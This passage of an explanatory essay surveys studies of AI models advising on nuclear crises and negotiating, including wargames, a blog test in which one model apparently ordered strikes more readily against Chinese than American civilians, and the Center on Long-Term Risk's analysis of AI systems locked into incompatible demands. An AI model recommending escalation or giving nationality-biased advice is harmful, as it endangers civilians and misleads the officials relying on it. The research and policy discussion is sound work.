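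Even the language used can affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), models played the same game in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An American and a Chinese official could consult the same model about the same crisis and get different advice only because they used different languages.

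### Do newer models behave differently?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Payne's tournament with models from late 2026. This is a serious gap, because his version of Claude dated from May 2025 and was already old when the study appeared. Two experiments from the spring of 2026 used somewhat newer models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions encouraged coercion, and the models escalated much less when the instructions emphasised norms. The study counted harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so the results don't show how close the models would come to war.

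In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models acting as analysts of the conflict with Iran generally rated the use of a nuclear weapon by anyone as unlikely and nuclear threats as more plausible. This analyst role is closer to a real adviser's work, and the answers were fairly sober. But an adviser can predict that others will hold back and still recommend escalation to its own side.

The only available test of the newest models seems to be an informal one on a blog. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an enemy is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it is a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when it would kill Chinese civilians and in none when it would kill Americans. The model struck in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, but never when it led China against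 the United States. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed it only weakly.

A blogger's test with one short scenario can't establish how Claude would advise a government. If the pattern is real, though, it would be a problem for any plan to use one AI system as a mediator between Washington and Beijing. Chinese officials would want to test such a mediator themselves by swapping the countries' names.

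### Negotiations that can end in a deal

Models behave better when a deal is possible. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025), people from many countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 100,000 times. Each agent tried to get good terms for its own side, unlike the Habermas Machine, which looks for a statement a whole group can endorse. The researchers scored the instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and interest in the other side, and for dominance, such as assertiveness.

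Warm agents reached agreements more often. Dominant agents won better terms in the deals they made, but dominance had no significant effect on most other outcomes. Which trait is more valuable depends on how much harm a failed negotiation does. For example, a warm agent that gets 48 points from each deal and makes 90 deals in 100 attempts would earn 4,320 points, while a colder one that gets 52 points and makes 80 deals would earn 4,160. If each failure also subtracted 100 points, the warm agent's lead would grow from 160 to 1,160. In a nuclear crisis, where failure can do far more harm than any deal does good, warmth should matter much more than in a sale.

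An agent can be both warm and assertive, and Vaccaro and colleagues think the two traits may complement each other. Their results are encouraging, but the agents bargained under ordinary commercial conditions. Neither side could attack the other, and neither had to worry that the other would grow stronger and break the agreement.

### When both systems demand 60%

More capable negotiators might still fail. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how advanced AI could cause very bad outcomes, explains why this could happen even with AI systems that do exactly what their developers want. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid nuclear war in 1962 but came close to one anyway.

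Suppose two AI systems have to divide a prize of 100 and get nothing if they disagree. Each developer can build either a flexible system or one that demands 60 and refuses anything less. A flexible system accepts 40 when its rival insists on 60, and two flexible systems split the prize equally.

| | B demands 60 | B is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 0 each | A 60, B 40 |
| **A is flexible** | A 40, B 60 | 50 each |

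If A's developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that B will demand 60, a firm demand for 60 is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 on average, while flexibility is worth 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 50 = 49. The developer therefore builds the firm system. If B's developer reasons in the same way, the two demands add up to 120 and both sides get nothing. Negotiation fails here because both sides are bound to demands they can't lower, whereas in Powell's model peace fails because a state can't bind itself to a promise.

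If B's developer could see A's commitment before making its own, it would choose flexibility and take the 40. The danger is therefore greatest in a close race, when each developer fixes its system's behaviour before knowing what the other has done.

Two AI negotiators can fail to agree even if neither is greedy. One might treat an equal split as fair, while the other thinks shares should match the computing power each side contributed. If the second side contributed 60%, the systems will demand 50% and 60%, and no division satisfies both. Each might refuse a worse offer, even if refusing leaves it much worse off, because a system that accepts anything is easy to exploit. AI systems could pick up such rules from training or by imitating people, whose ideas of fairness also differ. In experiments where one person offers another a share of some money, the average offer ranged from 25% to 57%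 across 15 small-scale societies.

Two systems can also begin with different beliefs about each other. If one means its threat and the other is convinced the threat is a bluff, they may fight even though both are reasoning well.

Leaving negotiation to AI systems would not ensure agreement, even if they were much better negotiators than people. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that any rule for dividing what is in dispute favours one side, so the systems would first have to bargain over the rule. They might avoid this by discussing which principles of fairness both could accept, which is close to what Habermas meant by deliberation. But nothing guarantees that developers will build systems willing to do that, and a system with a fixed demand can't be persuaded to drop it.

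### Agreeing on the rules beforehand

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants developers to coordinate before they deploy such systems. Developers don't yet know which rule would favour them, so they have less to fight over, and most people care more about avoiding a disaster than about gaining a slightly larger share. They could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways or build one system together. The Center on Long-Term Risk leans towards a joint system because it removes the need for AIs to bargain with each other, but it expects most developers to prefer separate, compatible systems, which are easier to organise. Anyone who wants power to remain divided has a further reason to prefer separate systems.

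The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agreements between developers to build compatible systems to be largely self-enforcing, but this depends on the terms. Suppose two systems are negotiating how to divide 100 units. If both developers promise to build systems that insist on exactly half, neither gains by secretly raising its system's demand to 60, because the talks would fail. If both promise to build flexible systems, either can gain by secretly building one that holds firm, because it would win 60 instead of 50. An agreement to be flexible therefore needs inspection, while an agreement on one definite rule may not.

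Negotiators' ignorance of which rule would favor them may also help less than the Center on Long-Term Risk hopes. The United States already leads in AI and computing power, so its negotiators can guess that they would do better under a rule that rewards contributions than under an equal split. They may know less about who will lead in ten years, which is a reason to settle the rule early.

Developers could also let their systems negotiate with each other in a closed environment before release and fix whatever makes talks break down. If each new system had to work with those already in use, the first developer could set the terms for everyone else, which would give companies another reason to hurry. A realistic test between rival governments would also show each side how far the other's system would give way. They could start with invented disputes and versions of the systems that contain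 no real instructions.
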